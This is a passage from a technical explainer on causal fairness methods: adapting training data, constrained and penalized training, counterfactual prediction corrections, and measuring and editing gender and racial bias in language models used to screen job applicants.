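The method assumes that people would keep their rank if they changed group. No data can confirm this, because nobody observes the same person in both groups. If e follows a normal distribution, a rule that reversed everyone's rank, turning the same 3.5 into −1.5, would produce an identical distribution of scores. Plečko and Meinshausen therefore separate two guarantees. If ranks would stay the same, each person's prediction is the same as it would have been in the other group. If not, the predictions still have the same distribution in both groups, provided that the causal graph is right, there is no confounding and the user has named no resolving variables. With resolving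 variables, the distributions match when those variables are held at the same values.

When a variable has only a few levels, as years of schooling does, many people share the same value and have no exact rank. The program has to assign their ranks at random, so two women with identical records can end up with different adapted records.

Residual-based warping, which Ludwig Bothmann and two colleagues introduced in 2023, also works variable by variable. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) describes it alongside fairadapt. The method models each variable's average and computes a person's residual, the difference between their actual and predicted values. It then ranks that residual within the person's own group and assigns the value with the same rank in the other group. An average is easier to estimate than a whole distribution, but the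 method presumably works less well if the groups differ in more than their averages. In the hiring model, the residual of a score is e, so the two methods produce the same records.

Leininger and colleagues applied both methods to 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin. The gap between White and Black applicants' predicted approvals fell from 19 points to about 1, with little change in accuracy. They measured this on applications they had also adapted.

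### Which group is the baseline?

The choice of baseline, which already mattered when removing only the direct effect, now applies to both paths. In the hiring model, the employer can move group 1 down to group 0's level or move group 0 up to group 1's. The table shows what a model trained on each version of the data predicts for the same applicants as before, A (group 0, score 1) and B (group 1, score 2). The last column assumes that e is normally distributed.

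| Baseline | Average altered performance | Prediction | Applicant A | Applicant B | Share of applicants predicted to reach 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0 | W − 2X | 1 | 0 | 2% |
| Group 1 | 3 | 3 + W − 2X | 4 | 3 | 84% |

The ranking again stays the same, but almost nobody meets a fixed standard of 2 under the first version, while most applicants do under the second. True average performance is 1.5, so neither version forecasts performance well. The adjusted predictor's predictions lie halfway between the two.

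Plečko and Meinshausen make men the baseline in their example, which suits a lender that regards men's treatment as normal and women's as the deviation. Making women the baseline is just as easy to compute, and Leininger and colleagues note that warping can also run in either direction. If the records reflect unfair penalties for one group and unfair favors for the other, neither group's distribution shows what fair treatment would have produced.

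### Why the variables have to move in causal order

Matching quantiles is a simple case of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. For a single variable and the usual measures of cost, the cheapest map from group 0 to group 1 is

T(w) = F₁⁻¹(F₀(w))

F₀(w) is the share of group 0 at or below the value w, and F₁⁻¹ converts that share into the value with the same share of group 1 at or below it. In *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (2024, published in the AAAI proceedings in 2025), Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic use this connection to recast fairadapt's procedure as a chain of one-variable transports along a known causal graph. Each transport has an explicit formula, so an analyst can adapt a new applicant's record without repeating the whole calculation.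 Transporting several variables at once generally has no such formula unless they are normally distributed. Fernandes Machado and colleagues use the adapted records to check whether a model treats individuals fairly, but the same records could also be used for training.

In 2012, Dwork and colleagues proposed transporting all of one group's variables jointly onto the other's, which makes the groups' records statistically identical. Plečko and Bareinboim constructed a case in which this creates discrimination along a path that had none. This is a stronger reason than speed to transport one variable at a time.

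A company gives applicants a test on which half of the men and half of the women score high, and the rest score low. Half of the applicants also have good luck, which is independent of their score. Men get a job offer if they have a high score or good luck. Women get one if they have a low score or good luck. Three quarters of each sex receive offers, so there is no group gap. There is also no indirect effect, because sex does not influence the score.

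The company now transports women's scores and offers jointly onto men's. The penalty for changing a score is very small in this example, so the map with the lowest total penalty leaves every woman's offer unchanged and shuffles the scores. The table shows four equally common kinds of women. Its last column gives the result of applying the men's rule to the new scores, which is how one computes the indirect effect.

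| Woman's score | Luck | Actual offer | Score after transport | Chance of an offer under the men's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Good | Yes | High | 1 |
| High | Bad | No | Low | 0 |
| Low | Good | Yes | High or low, with equal chance | 1 |
| Low | Bad | Yes | High or low, with equal chance | 1/2 |

The last column averages 5/8. Men receive offers at a rate of 3/4, so the indirect effect is 5/8 − 3/4 = −1/8.

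Half the women now have high scores, just as half the men do. But the map used each woman's offer to set her new score, and her offer depended partly on luck. As a result, the women's new scores are correlated with luck, which they should not be. Three quarters of low-scoring women are now unlucky, compared with half of low-scoring men, so the men's rule rejects these women more often.

Transporting the variables in causal order prevents this. The company first transports the scores alone. Men's and women's scores already have the same distribution, so no score changes. Then it transports offers among people with the same score. All high-scoring women now get an offer, as high-scoring men do, and half of the low-scoring women lose theirs. The first step doesn't depend on luck, so the new scores remain independent of it and the indirect effect is zero.

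Plečko and Bareinboim turn this into a general procedure that moves confounders first, then mediators, then the outcome, each conditional on the variables already moved. The user can exempt confounders or mediators whose influence is acceptable. They prove that the transformed outcome has no direct effect, no indirect effect unless the user exempted the mediators, and no spurious effect unless the user exempted the confounders. The theorem covers only the transformed records, so it does not guarantee the same for a model trained on them.

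### Clean data do not guarantee a clean model

*A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* reasoned that a model would learn the altered decisions and so would not discriminate. A later paper by the same three researchers showed that this is too optimistic. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, study yes-or-no predictions and treat the protected attribute's whole effect as unfair. They prove an identity for the training data:

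gap in predictions = gap in labels + error bias

A label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The error bias is (false positives − false negatives) in one group minus the same difference in the other, each divided by the size of its group. Every false positive gives a group one more favorable prediction than its labels contain, and every false negative gives it one fewer. The gap between the groups' rates of favorable predictions therefore equals the gap between their rates of favorable labels plus the error bias.

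The hiring model shows how large the error bias can be. Suppose the employer relabels past applicants so that those who scored above their own group's average count as suitable. Half of each group is then suitable, so the labels contain no gap. The employer trains a model that uses only the score and applies a single cutoff to everyone. If e is normal, cutoffs of 0 and 2 tie for the fewest mistakes. At 0, the model classifies group 0 perfectly, accepting 50% of it, but accepts 98% of group 1. This 48-point gap consists entirely of false positives in group 1. If the model could also use group membership, it would apply a cutoff of 0 to group 0 and 2 to group 1, make no mistakes and produce no gap.

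Zhang and colleagues also give a condition that restores the guarantee. If the repair changes only the labels, and the sum of the label gap and the error bias stays within a threshold τ, then the gap among new applicants is at most τ plus a margin for sampling error. The probability that this bound fails shrinks as the data set grows. Because the condition limits the sum, neither balanced labels nor balanced errors are sufficient on their own.

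Their experiments used artificial data modeled on the Adult records, in which sex changed the chance of a high income by 13 points. The figures below are averages over 100 samples of 10,000 records, and the model was a decision tree. In the second and third repairs, the researchers also flipped some of the model's predictions at random to reduce the error bias.

| Repair | Gap in altered training data | Gap in predictions |
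|---|---|---|
| Change labels | 0.0002 | 0.061 |
| Change labels, then flip predictions | 0.0002 | 0.013 |
| Change traits, then flip predictions | 0.001 | 0.107 |

Changing people's traits failed badly, and more data did not help. With only 500 records, the gap in the last row was 0.092. The method fails because new applicants arrive with unaltered traits. In the hiring model, a program trained on records moved to group 0's level learns to predict performance equal to the score. Group 1's extra 2 points were missing from the training data but are present in every new application from that group, so a gap of 2 returns.

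Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that pre-processing should change only the labels, which is right for a model that receives raw applications. Fairadapt avoids the problem by adapting each new application before the model sees it, and Plečko and Meinshausen's guarantee is for the adaptation and model used together. With this method, the employer subtracts 2 from every new score in group 1, so it must know at the time of hiring who belongs to that group.

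To guarantee fairness on new data, Salimi and colleagues require the repair to preserve the distribution of the protected attribute and the disallowed variables among people with the same allowed traits. Independent coupling satisfies this condition by construction. The logic solver satisfies it only approximately, so its guarantee for new applicants is weaker. In their tests, though, the remaining discrimination was not statistically significant in most cases.

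### Changing a person's recorded history

Some alterations make the data more accurate, such as separating a husband's salary from his wife's if the Adult data list hers as his. Fairadapt and warping instead alter the data to fit an imagined world in which protected attributes have no effect on outcomes. Leininger and colleagues call this world "fictitious and normatively desired". They justify giving all groups the same average outcome by assuming that the real-world differences come entirely from past discrimination and biased data collection. Someone who thinks a difference has another source will consider the alteration an error.

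When a bank adapts its training data, a customer who defaulted on a loan may appear as one who repaid it. The bank might reasonably use the adapted record to decide whom to lend to, if the default resulted from unfair treatment elsewhere. But the record is a poor basis for deciding how much money to set aside against future defaults, because the bank will still lose money on actual defaults. The bank therefore has to keep the original records, and anyone who receives only the adapted version needs to know that it has been changed.

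The methods also differ in whether their output describes identifiable people. Zhang, Wu and Wu generate a data set from altered probabilities, and its records don't correspond to real people. Fairadapt produces a new record for each real person. Plečko and Meinshausen count this as an advantage because a woman can see the program's estimate of what her education and salary would have been had she been a man. But these estimates depend on the assumption about ranks, and they can be wrong for nearly everyone even when the group totals are exactly right.

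Suppose the two-point difference in scores comes from schooling. Everyone in group 1 went to a good school, where scores average 2. Half of group 0 went to the same schools and did equally well, while the other half went to bad schools, which lowered each of their scores by 4 points. Group 0 then averages 0, as before. Take two members of group 0 who would both have scored 3 with good schooling. One went to a good school and scored 3, and the other went to a bad school and scored −1. If the random terms are normal and the employer replaces each group 0 score with the group 1 score at the same rank, the first person's score rises to 3.4 and the second's to 1.8. The first person gains 0.4 without having lost anything, while the second regains only 2.8 of the 4 points lost. If the employer had recorded each applicant's school and included it in the causal graph, the same procedure would have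 given both of them a 3.

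## Constraining the model and correcting its outputs

An employer who would rather not rewrite anyone's record can restrict the model instead. Constrained training minimizes error, as ordinary training does, but only among predictors whose unfair effects are zero or nearly zero. The employer can also train a model in the ordinary way and correct its output each time someone applies.

### Training under a limit

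Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, turned their path-specific definition of discrimination into a training method. Fitting a statistical model usually means choosing the parameters that maximize the likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the recorded data. Nabi and Shpitser add a condition:

Maximize the likelihood, subject to ε₁ ≤ g ≤ ε₂

Here g is an estimate of the effect along the unfair paths, and the user sets the bounds ε₁ and ε₂ according to how much discrimination to tolerate. The fitted model describes what they call a "fair world", which is as close to the recorded world as the bounds allow.

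In a linear model where only the direct path is unfair, g is the coefficient on the protected attribute. Nabi and Shpitser point out that setting it to zero is equivalent to dropping the attribute and refitting the model. In the hiring model, this gives the refitted predictor, 0.25 + 1.25W, which lets the score serve as a proxy for group membership.

Making a prediction for a new applicant is harder, because applicants come from the real world and the model describes the fair one. Nabi and Shpitser use only the traits whose distribution the constraint could not have changed, and average over the rest. Which traits the employer can use depends on how it estimates the unfair effect. If the estimate relies only on a model of job performance, as in the linear case, the employer can still use the applicant's score. Nabi and Shpitser's more general estimate also relies on a model of how group membership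 affects scores, so the employer must replace the applicant's score with an average over the applicant's group. Everyone in group 0 then gets a prediction of 0.25, and everyone in group 1 gets 2.75.

That is hard to defend as a hiring rule. The difference of 2.5 represents influence through the score, which the employer accepts, but members of group 1 now receive it regardless of their scores. Nabi and Shpitser regard some loss of information as unavoidable because they think making the best use of everything known about a person is what makes a prediction discriminatory. If the data include confounders such as age, their method can at least use those to distinguish between people.

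### The COMPAS and Adult tests

Nabi and Shpitser tried their method on the COMPAS records of Black and white defendants, predicting who would reoffend. They accepted the influence of race through prior convictions and treated only the direct path as unfair. Without a constraint, changing a defendant's race from white to Black along the direct path multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. They required this multiplier to lie between 0.95 and 1.05, where 1 means no effect. Their Bayesian model sampled many collections of decision trees, and they enforced this limit by rejecting every sample that broke it.

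The unconstrained model was right 67.8% of the time and the constrained one 66.4%. Deleting race from the outcome model reduced accuracy further, to 64.0%. Nabi and Shpitser expected this order because race is informative and deleting it discards more information than the constraint requires. But the differences are small, and they give no margins of error.

They also tried to audit the commercial COMPAS program. They could not see its formula or all of its inputs, so they modeled its scores from prior convictions and demographic traits. They estimated the direct effect as an odds ratio of 2.1 and called the program "severely discriminatory". But COMPAS also uses family history and social status, which their graph omits, so their estimate counts any influence of race through those inputs as direct.

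On the Adult data, they treated the direct effect of sex on income as unfair, along with any effect that passes through marital status. Influence through education, occupation and working hours was acceptable unless it had first passed through marital status. In the unconstrained model, a woman's odds of a high income would have been 3.16 times as high if her sex had counted as male along the unfair paths. Constraining this ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%.

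Most of this loss probably comes from the scoring rule. The constrained model predicts income from sex, age and nationality, and averages over marital status, education and work. Removing only sex left accuracy at 82%, but sex could still influence the predictions through marital status.

### A loophole in the average

Nabi and Shpitser described their optimization problem as computationally challenging. *Statistical learning for constrained functional parameters in infinite-dimensional models* (2024) later gave an explicit formula for the case where only the direct effect must be zero. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2024) extended the approach to other sets of paths. The solution subtracts a correction from the most accurate predictor available. With squared error, the correction is largest for combinations of traits that have a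 large weight in the unfair effect but are rare in the population.

The hiring model shows what this can lead to. If e is normally distributed and the predictor can take any shape, the most accurate one with a zero direct effect is

Group 0: R = W + 0.018

Group 1: R = 1 + W − 0.018 × exp(2 − 2W)

Applicant A, from group 0 with a score of 1, gets a prediction of 1.02, compared with 1 from the full predictor. Applicant B, from group 1 with a score of 2, still gets almost exactly 3. The gap between the groups falls only from 3 to 2.96. Nearly everyone in group 1 keeps the one-point advantage that the constraint was supposed to remove.

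The penalty falls instead on the few members of group 1 with very low scores. Someone who scored −2 would get −8.3 instead of −1, but only about one in 30,000 members of group 1 scores that low. The natural direct effect compares the groups at scores typical of group 0, where low scores are much more common. Large reductions for a few people in group 1 can therefore cancel a small advantage for the rest of the group, with almost no loss of accuracy. This can't happen with a linear predictor, because its direct effect is the same at every score. With a flexible model, an auditor should check the effect at different scores as well as its average.

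A constraint can also fail because the estimate behind it is wrong. Nabi and Shpitser simulated 4,000 records with a direct effect of about 3, then fitted an outcome model of the wrong form. They constrained the estimated effect to between −0.5 and 0.5, and the estimate fell within that range. But a more robust estimator put the effect in the constrained model at 3.07, so the constraint had removed none of it.

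The robust estimator combines models of group membership, the mediator and the outcome, and is reliable if any two of them are correct. Nabi and Shpitser recommend either this estimator or one that doesn't use the outcome model. Developers can then choose the outcome model for its accuracy without affecting the fairness estimate. However, both estimators lead to predictions based only on confounders. The hiring model has none, so every applicant would get the same prediction.

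### Holding allowed effects at their true size

In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) build a training method from their requirement that allowed effects match those in the recorded outcome. They say the requirement is meant to prevent a model from amplifying bias along paths that people accept.

The requirement also closes the loophole in the hiring model. With a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of 2, group 1's average prediction must be exactly 2 points above group 0's. A predictor can no longer meet the conditions by drastically lowering the predictions for a few people in group 1 while everyone else in the group keeps the extra point. The trimmed predictor, 0.5 + W, is now the most accurate one that meets the conditions, even when predictors can take any shape.

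Exact constraints are difficult to impose on a neural network, so Plečko and Bareinboim use penalties. The network minimizes

prediction error + λ × (sum of squared deviations from the targets)

Each group has one deviation for each of the direct, indirect and spurious effects, and a single weight, λ, multiplies them all. Missing the target for an allowed effect therefore carries the same penalty as leaving an unfair effect of the same size.

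The table shows what different weights do to a linear predictor in the hiring model when only the direct effect is unfair.

| λ | Direct effect (target 0) | Indirect effect (target 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 2.14 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 2.02 |

A small weight reduces the direct effect but shifts some of it onto the score, as deleting group membership does. A larger weight brings both effects close to their targets, but too large a weight may make the network less accurate.

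Plečko and Bareinboim find the weight λ by binary search. They split the data into training and evaluation sets and start with a range from zero to some large number. At each step, they train a network with λ at the middle of the range, then test on the evaluation data whether each effect matches its target. If any test rejects the match, λ was too small and the search continues in the upper half of the range. Otherwise, it continues in the lower half to look for a smaller weight that also passes. The search stops when the range is narrow enough.

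Using separate data guards against a model that looks fair only on the records it learned from. But a model can pass the tests because they failed to detect a deviation, not because none exists. Suppose the evaluation data measure the direct effect with a standard error of 0.1. A test at the usual 5% level would then miss a remaining effect of 0.17 more often than not, and the search would move on to a smaller weight. An employer with few records can therefore end up with a more discriminatory model than one with many. Plečko and Bareinboim expect the method to improve as both parts of the data grow.

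Penalties can also target fairness for individuals. In *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023) train neural networks to estimate what people's mediators would have been in the other group, then use these estimates to penalize a predictor that isn't counterfactually fair. They prove guarantees for the method, but any such penalty depends on how well the networks estimate these unobserved mediators.

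### Correcting a person's traits at prediction time

In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, an early version of the paper Chiappa published in 2019, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) object to constraining the model. They argue that constraints distort the model of how the data arose, and that averaging over an applicant's traits wastes information. They prefer to model the data as they are, including the unfair paths, and remove the unfair part of each person's traits when making a prediction.

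A model with two mediators shows the procedure:

M = 2X + m

L = X + M + l

Y = X + M + L + u

Suppose M is a rating from an applicant's former manager, L is the seniority of the applicant's last job, and Y is performance in the new job. The employer believes managers overrated group 1, so it rejects the arrow from group to rating, along with the direct arrow from group to performance. It accepts the arrow from group to seniority. An applicant from group 1 has a rating of 3 and a seniority of 5, and group 0 is the baseline.

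1. Recover the random terms from the equations: m = 3 − 2 = 1 and l = 5 − 1 − 3 = 1.
2. Recompute the rating with X set to 0, which gives 1.
3. Recompute seniority from the corrected rating, but keep X at 1 because this arrow is allowed. The result is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.
4. Predict performance with X set to 0 on the direct path: 0 + 1 + 3 = 4.

The uncorrected prediction would have been 9. Although the arrow from group membership to seniority is acceptable, seniority had to change because part of it came from the inflated rating.

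The corrected prediction for any applicant is X + 2m + l. It keeps m, which is what the rating reveals about the individual, and the allowed influence of X on seniority. Chiappa and Gillam compare this with the approach of Kilbertus and colleagues, which would cancel the rating completely and leave X + l. Nabi and Shpitser's averaging would remove both m and l, giving every member of a group the same prediction.

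In the smaller hiring model, correcting both paths with group 0 as the baseline gives W − 2X. Fairadapt produces the same prediction, but it also rewrites the training data.

The first step works only if the equations are right. If group membership raises ratings more for older applicants and the model omits this difference, the extra influence ends up in the estimate of m. The correction then treats it as part of the individual and leaves it in the prediction. Chiappa and Gillam demonstrate the problem with simulated data. To address it, they give each mediator that needs correcting a hidden variable that represents what is individual about the person, and they penalize the model during training if this variable's distribution differs between groups.

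For complicated data, a neural network infers a range of plausible hidden values for each person. The system draws several hundred of these values, recomputes the person's mediators for each, and averages the predictions.

Chiappa and Gillam first tested their method on records of 4,526 Berkeley applicants, which they altered to favor men and penalize women. Predictions of the altered decisions from department alone were 67.9% accurate, and adding sex raised this to 71.6%. They aimed to match the lower figure, because the extra accuracy came from reproducing the discrimination. Their method was 67.1% accurate.

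The experiment on the Adult data used almost the same causal graph as Nabi and Shpitser's, with the same paths rejected. The table follows one model through training, with the penalty starting after 5,000 steps. The last column shows how much the hidden variable for marital status still differed between men and women.

| Training steps | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction | Remaining difference |
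|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 82.88% | 81.66% | 610.85 |
| 8,000 | 82.85% | 80.21% | 6.73 |
| 15,000 | 82.71% | 79.41% | 2.97 |
| 20,000 | 80.60% | 73.98% | 3.19 |

After 15,000 training steps, the corrected predictions were about 79% accurate, compared with 72% for Nabi and Shpitser's constrained model. Longer training lowered their accuracy to a level that Chiappa and Gillam compare to that of a "dummy classifier", though it was still above Nabi and Shpitser's 72%.

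The comparison is less complete on fairness because Nabi and Shpitser report the effect that remains along the unfair paths, while Chiappa and Gillam report in their tables how similar the distributions of the hidden variables are. The correction requires similar distributions, but their similarity doesn't prove that it has recovered the right value for each person.

A third test used data on 1,000 German loan applicants. The corrected and uncorrected predictions were both 76% accurate, and the hidden variables differed little between men and women even before the penalty was applied.

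### Two ways to average predictions

In Chiappa and Gillam's altered Berkeley data, both sexes were treated unfairly, in opposite directions, so they used neither sex as the baseline and averaged over the two. Other methods use only averaging, so they can be applied to a model that someone else has already trained.

*CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) averages two of the model's predictions, one with the protected attribute set to 0 and one with it set to 1, leaving all other traits unchanged. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also averages two predictions, but first recomputes the traits that the attribute influences. The table applies both methods to the full predictor, X + W.

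| Applicant | Method | Prediction as group 0 | Prediction as group 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Change X only | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| A | Change X and recompute W | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| B | Change X only | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| B | Change X and recompute W | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

Changing X alone gives the trimmed predictor, 0.5 + W, which removes the direct effect and keeps the influence of the score. Also recomputing the score gives the adjusted predictor, 1.5 + W − 2X, which is counterfactually fair. Both methods have "counterfactual" in their names, but only the second recomputes what would have been different about the person. Arévalo and Oliva say they use the word in a purely operational sense.

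Their method needs no causal graph, and a lender can use it without knowing an applicant's group. They prove that it equalizes the groups' average predictions if the other traits are independent of the protected attribute. In that case there are no mediators, and the direct effect is the only one to remove. Real traits are rarely independent of race or sex, and a gap between the groups remained in all nine of their tests. The table gives the difference between groups in the rate of favorable predictions, in percentage points, before and after averaging. The protected attribute is sex in the Adult data, race in COMPAS and age in German Credit.

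| Data set | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 18.7 → 11.6 | 19.3 → 18.4 | 18.5 → 16.5 |
| COMPAS | 23.6 → 16.3 | 18.3 → 13.4 | 18.2 → 14.1 |
| German Credit | 10.7 → 5.1 | 6.0 → 4.3 | 7.0 → 4.1 |

Accuracy changed by less than 0.7 points in every case. But the random forest on the Adult data hardly improved, presumably because it relied more on traits associated with sex than on sex itself. Averaging has no effect on a model that ignores the protected attribute. For example, the refitted predictor, 0.25 + 1.25W, makes the same prediction whichever value of X the employer enters, so its gap remains 2.5.

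The same case contradicts one of the guarantees. Arévalo and Oliva's Theorem 4 limits the remaining difference in equalized odds to half the average change in prediction when the attribute changes. That limit is zero for the refitted predictor, yet its predictions average 0.625 higher in group 1 among applicants who perform equally well. The theorem covers yes-or-no outcomes, but the same problem arises with those outcomes because a trait such as the score can differ between groups even among people with the same outcome. Arévalo and Oliva suggest using the limit to certify that a model meets a regulator's threshold, but a model that discriminates entirely through proxies would pass.

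Zhou and colleagues prove that no counterfactually fair predictor has a smaller expected error than their average when each prediction is weighted by its group's share of the population. For squared error, this follows because a counterfactually fair predictor must give both versions of a person the same prediction. The full model's prediction for each version is the best number for that version alone, so the best shared number is the average of the two, weighted by how often each version occurs. If 80% of applicants belonged to group 0, A would get 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 instead of 2.5.

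The proof assumes that the protected attribute is independent of people's random terms, and that a person's group and traits determine those terms exactly. The hiring model satisfies both conditions, since e = W − 2X. The individual and average readings of counterfactual fairness then coincide. The second condition fails if, for example, two people reached the same score in different ways that the data don't record.

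Zhou and colleagues also calculate how far apart the predictions for the two versions of a person can be when the recomputed traits are wrong. If the error is at most ε, and predictions change by at most K for each unit of change in the traits, the difference is at most Kε. Suppose the employer thinks that group membership adds 1.5 points to the score, when it really adds 2. A then gets (1 + 3.5)/2 = 2.25. Had A belonged to group 1 and scored 3, A would have gotten (1.5 + 4)/2 = 2.75. The difference of 0.5 equals the limit.

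Badly recomputed traits can also describe people unlike any in the training data, and the model's predictions for such people are unreliable. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest adding each person's recomputed record to the training data, labeled with that person's actual outcome.

They tested this version on simulated law students, with gender as the protected attribute and first-year grades as the outcome. A generative model trained on real student records produced both the students and their true counterfactuals, which were withheld from the predictors. The method had smaller errors and smaller counterfactual differences than two earlier methods. This shows that it can handle imperfect estimates in simulation, but no one can check the counterfactuals of the real students.

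### A model trained on invented worlds

Recomputing someone's traits normally requires a causal model. In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) try to do without one. FairPFN is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and it works on tables of data. It reads a whole data set at once and makes predictions for new people without further training. The user has to identify the protected attribute but doesn't supply a causal graph.

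Robertson and colleagues trained FairPFN on data from about 1.5 million structural causal models, each a small random neural network with a binary protected attribute that has no causes. Each network first generated a biased data set. The researchers then removed every arrow leaving the protected attribute and generated the outcomes again. FairPFN learned to predict these new outcomes from the biased data. Training took about three days on a single graphics card.

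FairPFN's first test used 600 new artificial data sets with known true effects. In 40% of them, no competing method was both fairer and more accurate than FairPFN, even though some competitors had access to the true causal quantities. FairPFN usually reduced the average effect of the protected attribute to within 0.2 of zero on a probability scale. The larger errors came mainly from data sets with fewer than 250 records. When the attribute had only a direct effect, changing the attribute and averaging the predictions did better, as expected.

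On law school admissions and the Adult data, the protected attribute's average effect on FairPFN's predictions fell below 0.01, and accuracy stayed close to that of an unconstrained model. Changing a person's protected attribute moved the prediction by less than 0.05 in the law school data and less than 0.2 in Adult. FairPFN's predictions differed by 0.02 on average from those obtained by averaging factual and counterfactual predictions. But Robertson and colleagues computed these counterfactuals from assumed causal graphs. A lender could use FairPFN without a graph, but would still need one to check individual predictions this way.

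Assumptions built into the artificial worlds replace the graph. The most important is that every effect of the protected attribute is unfair, which simplifies the task considerably, as the hiring model and its twin show. They generate the same data, but W is an entrance test in one and a supervisor's later rating in the other. If the employer cuts every arrow leaving X, the best prediction of the resulting performance is W − 2X in both, so the order of events doesn't matter. But if only the direct effect is unfair, the employer needs to know the order, because that effect is 1 in the original and 3 in the twin. FairPFN can't remove selected paths, which Robertson and colleagues leave for future work.

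When data cannot settle a question, such as whether people would keep their rank if they changed group, FairPFN uses whichever explanation was more common in the artificial worlds it was trained on. This is a reasonable way to guess, but a rejected applicant would have trouble challenging the assumption because it isn't written down as an arrow in a causal graph.

FairPFN assumes that the protected attribute has no causes. When Robertson and colleagues broke this assumption, FairPFN behaved like an ordinary classifier and stopped correcting for the attribute. This could matter for data such as the COMPAS records, where Plečko and Bareinboim treat age as a confounder of race. FairPFN also corrects for only one attribute at a time. In the law school data, it removed the influence of race but relied more heavily on sex than the unconstrained model did.

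## Language models: finding bias inside a network and editing it out

The repairs for models trained on tables rely on a column that records group membership. A language model that screens job applications works from free text, where names, pronouns, clubs and colleges all signal an applicant's race or sex, so an employer has no single entry to delete or correct. But these signals affect the answer through the network's components, and anyone with access to the network can change one component and rerun the rest. Researchers can test for bias by changing either the text or the network's internal activity.

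### Changing the name on a résumé

The outside test copies field experiments on human employers. Researchers change the name on a résumé, leave the rest alone and compare the model's decisions. This measures the effect of the name, and whether that can be treated as the effect of race is a separate question.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan asked 14 models whether to call back job applicants, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favored White names, and nine favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points. The gender gap also reversed, from 1.92 points in favor of men to as much as 5.80 in favor of women. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) also tested six models on three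 tasks, and all 22 gender biases it detected favored women, while all 21 racial or ethnic biases favored the minority group.

A different question can produce the opposite result. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1% to 3%. Besides the name, honorific and pronouns, the versions differed in their descriptions, which used words like "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers gave both versions the same descriptions, the name, honorific and pronouns explained between a third and three fifths of the gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect. The size of the measured effect of gender therefore depends on which signals the researchers change together.

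A model's hiring choices can depend on things that have nothing to do with the applicants. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) found that all six models it tested favored marginalized groups, but they also favored whichever candidate was listed first. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, listing order mattered about seven times as much as the candidate's group.

A name swap also misses any influence that runs through qualifications, because it holds them fixed. To measure that influence, *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) generated 60,884 résumés from US population statistics, so that education and experience differ between groups roughly as they do in reality. It then split the effect of race or gender on a model's score into a direct effect and two indirect effects, one through education and experience and the other through name and address. Both indirect effects were significant in 53 of 120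 tests. In six tests, the direct and indirect effects canceled, leaving almost no total effect.

The direct effect was significant in 49 of the 80 tests in which the résumé neither stated the attribute nor included a photograph. This is odd because a model can respond only to what is on the page. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred the attribute from details such as names. But names have their own path in the analysis, so their influence should not count as part of the direct effect. Some of it may be included anyway, because the researchers grouped the values of variables with many categories into broader ones before estimating the effects, which could have hidden differences between names.

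### Swapping activity inside the network

Researchers first applied the test inside a network to study gender bias. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated the parts of a network as mediators, working mainly with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. The layers contain many neurons, which are small units, and attention heads, which move information between words.

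In the main example, the model continues the phrase "The nurse said that". It gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, which raises the ratio to 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is a more than ninetyfold increase in the ratio.

To find one neuron's indirect effect, the researchers keep "nurse" in the text but set the neuron to the value it would have had with "man". For the direct effect, they change the word to "man" and hold the neuron at its "nurse" value. These are the natural direct and indirect effects from the hiring model, with a neuron in place of the test score. Estimating these effects for people requires assumptions about what would have happened to them in the other group. Researchers don't need those assumptions for a network because they can run it on both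 sentences.

A small part of the network carried much of the bias, and larger models were more biased. The direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the network is not linear.

### Does finding a bias show where to edit?

Finding the few components that carry a bias and then editing them is the canonical approach to gender bias, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods. But Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had already found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that this approach can fail, though they studied facts rather than bias.

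They began with 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. To locate a fact such as Paris being in France, they added noise to the word "Paris" so that the model no longer gave the correct answer. They then restored the original activity a few layers at a time. The more the correct answer recovered, the more information about the fact those layers carried. They then edited the weights of a single layer to make the model give a false answer, and checked whether edits worked better in the layers where the fact had been located.

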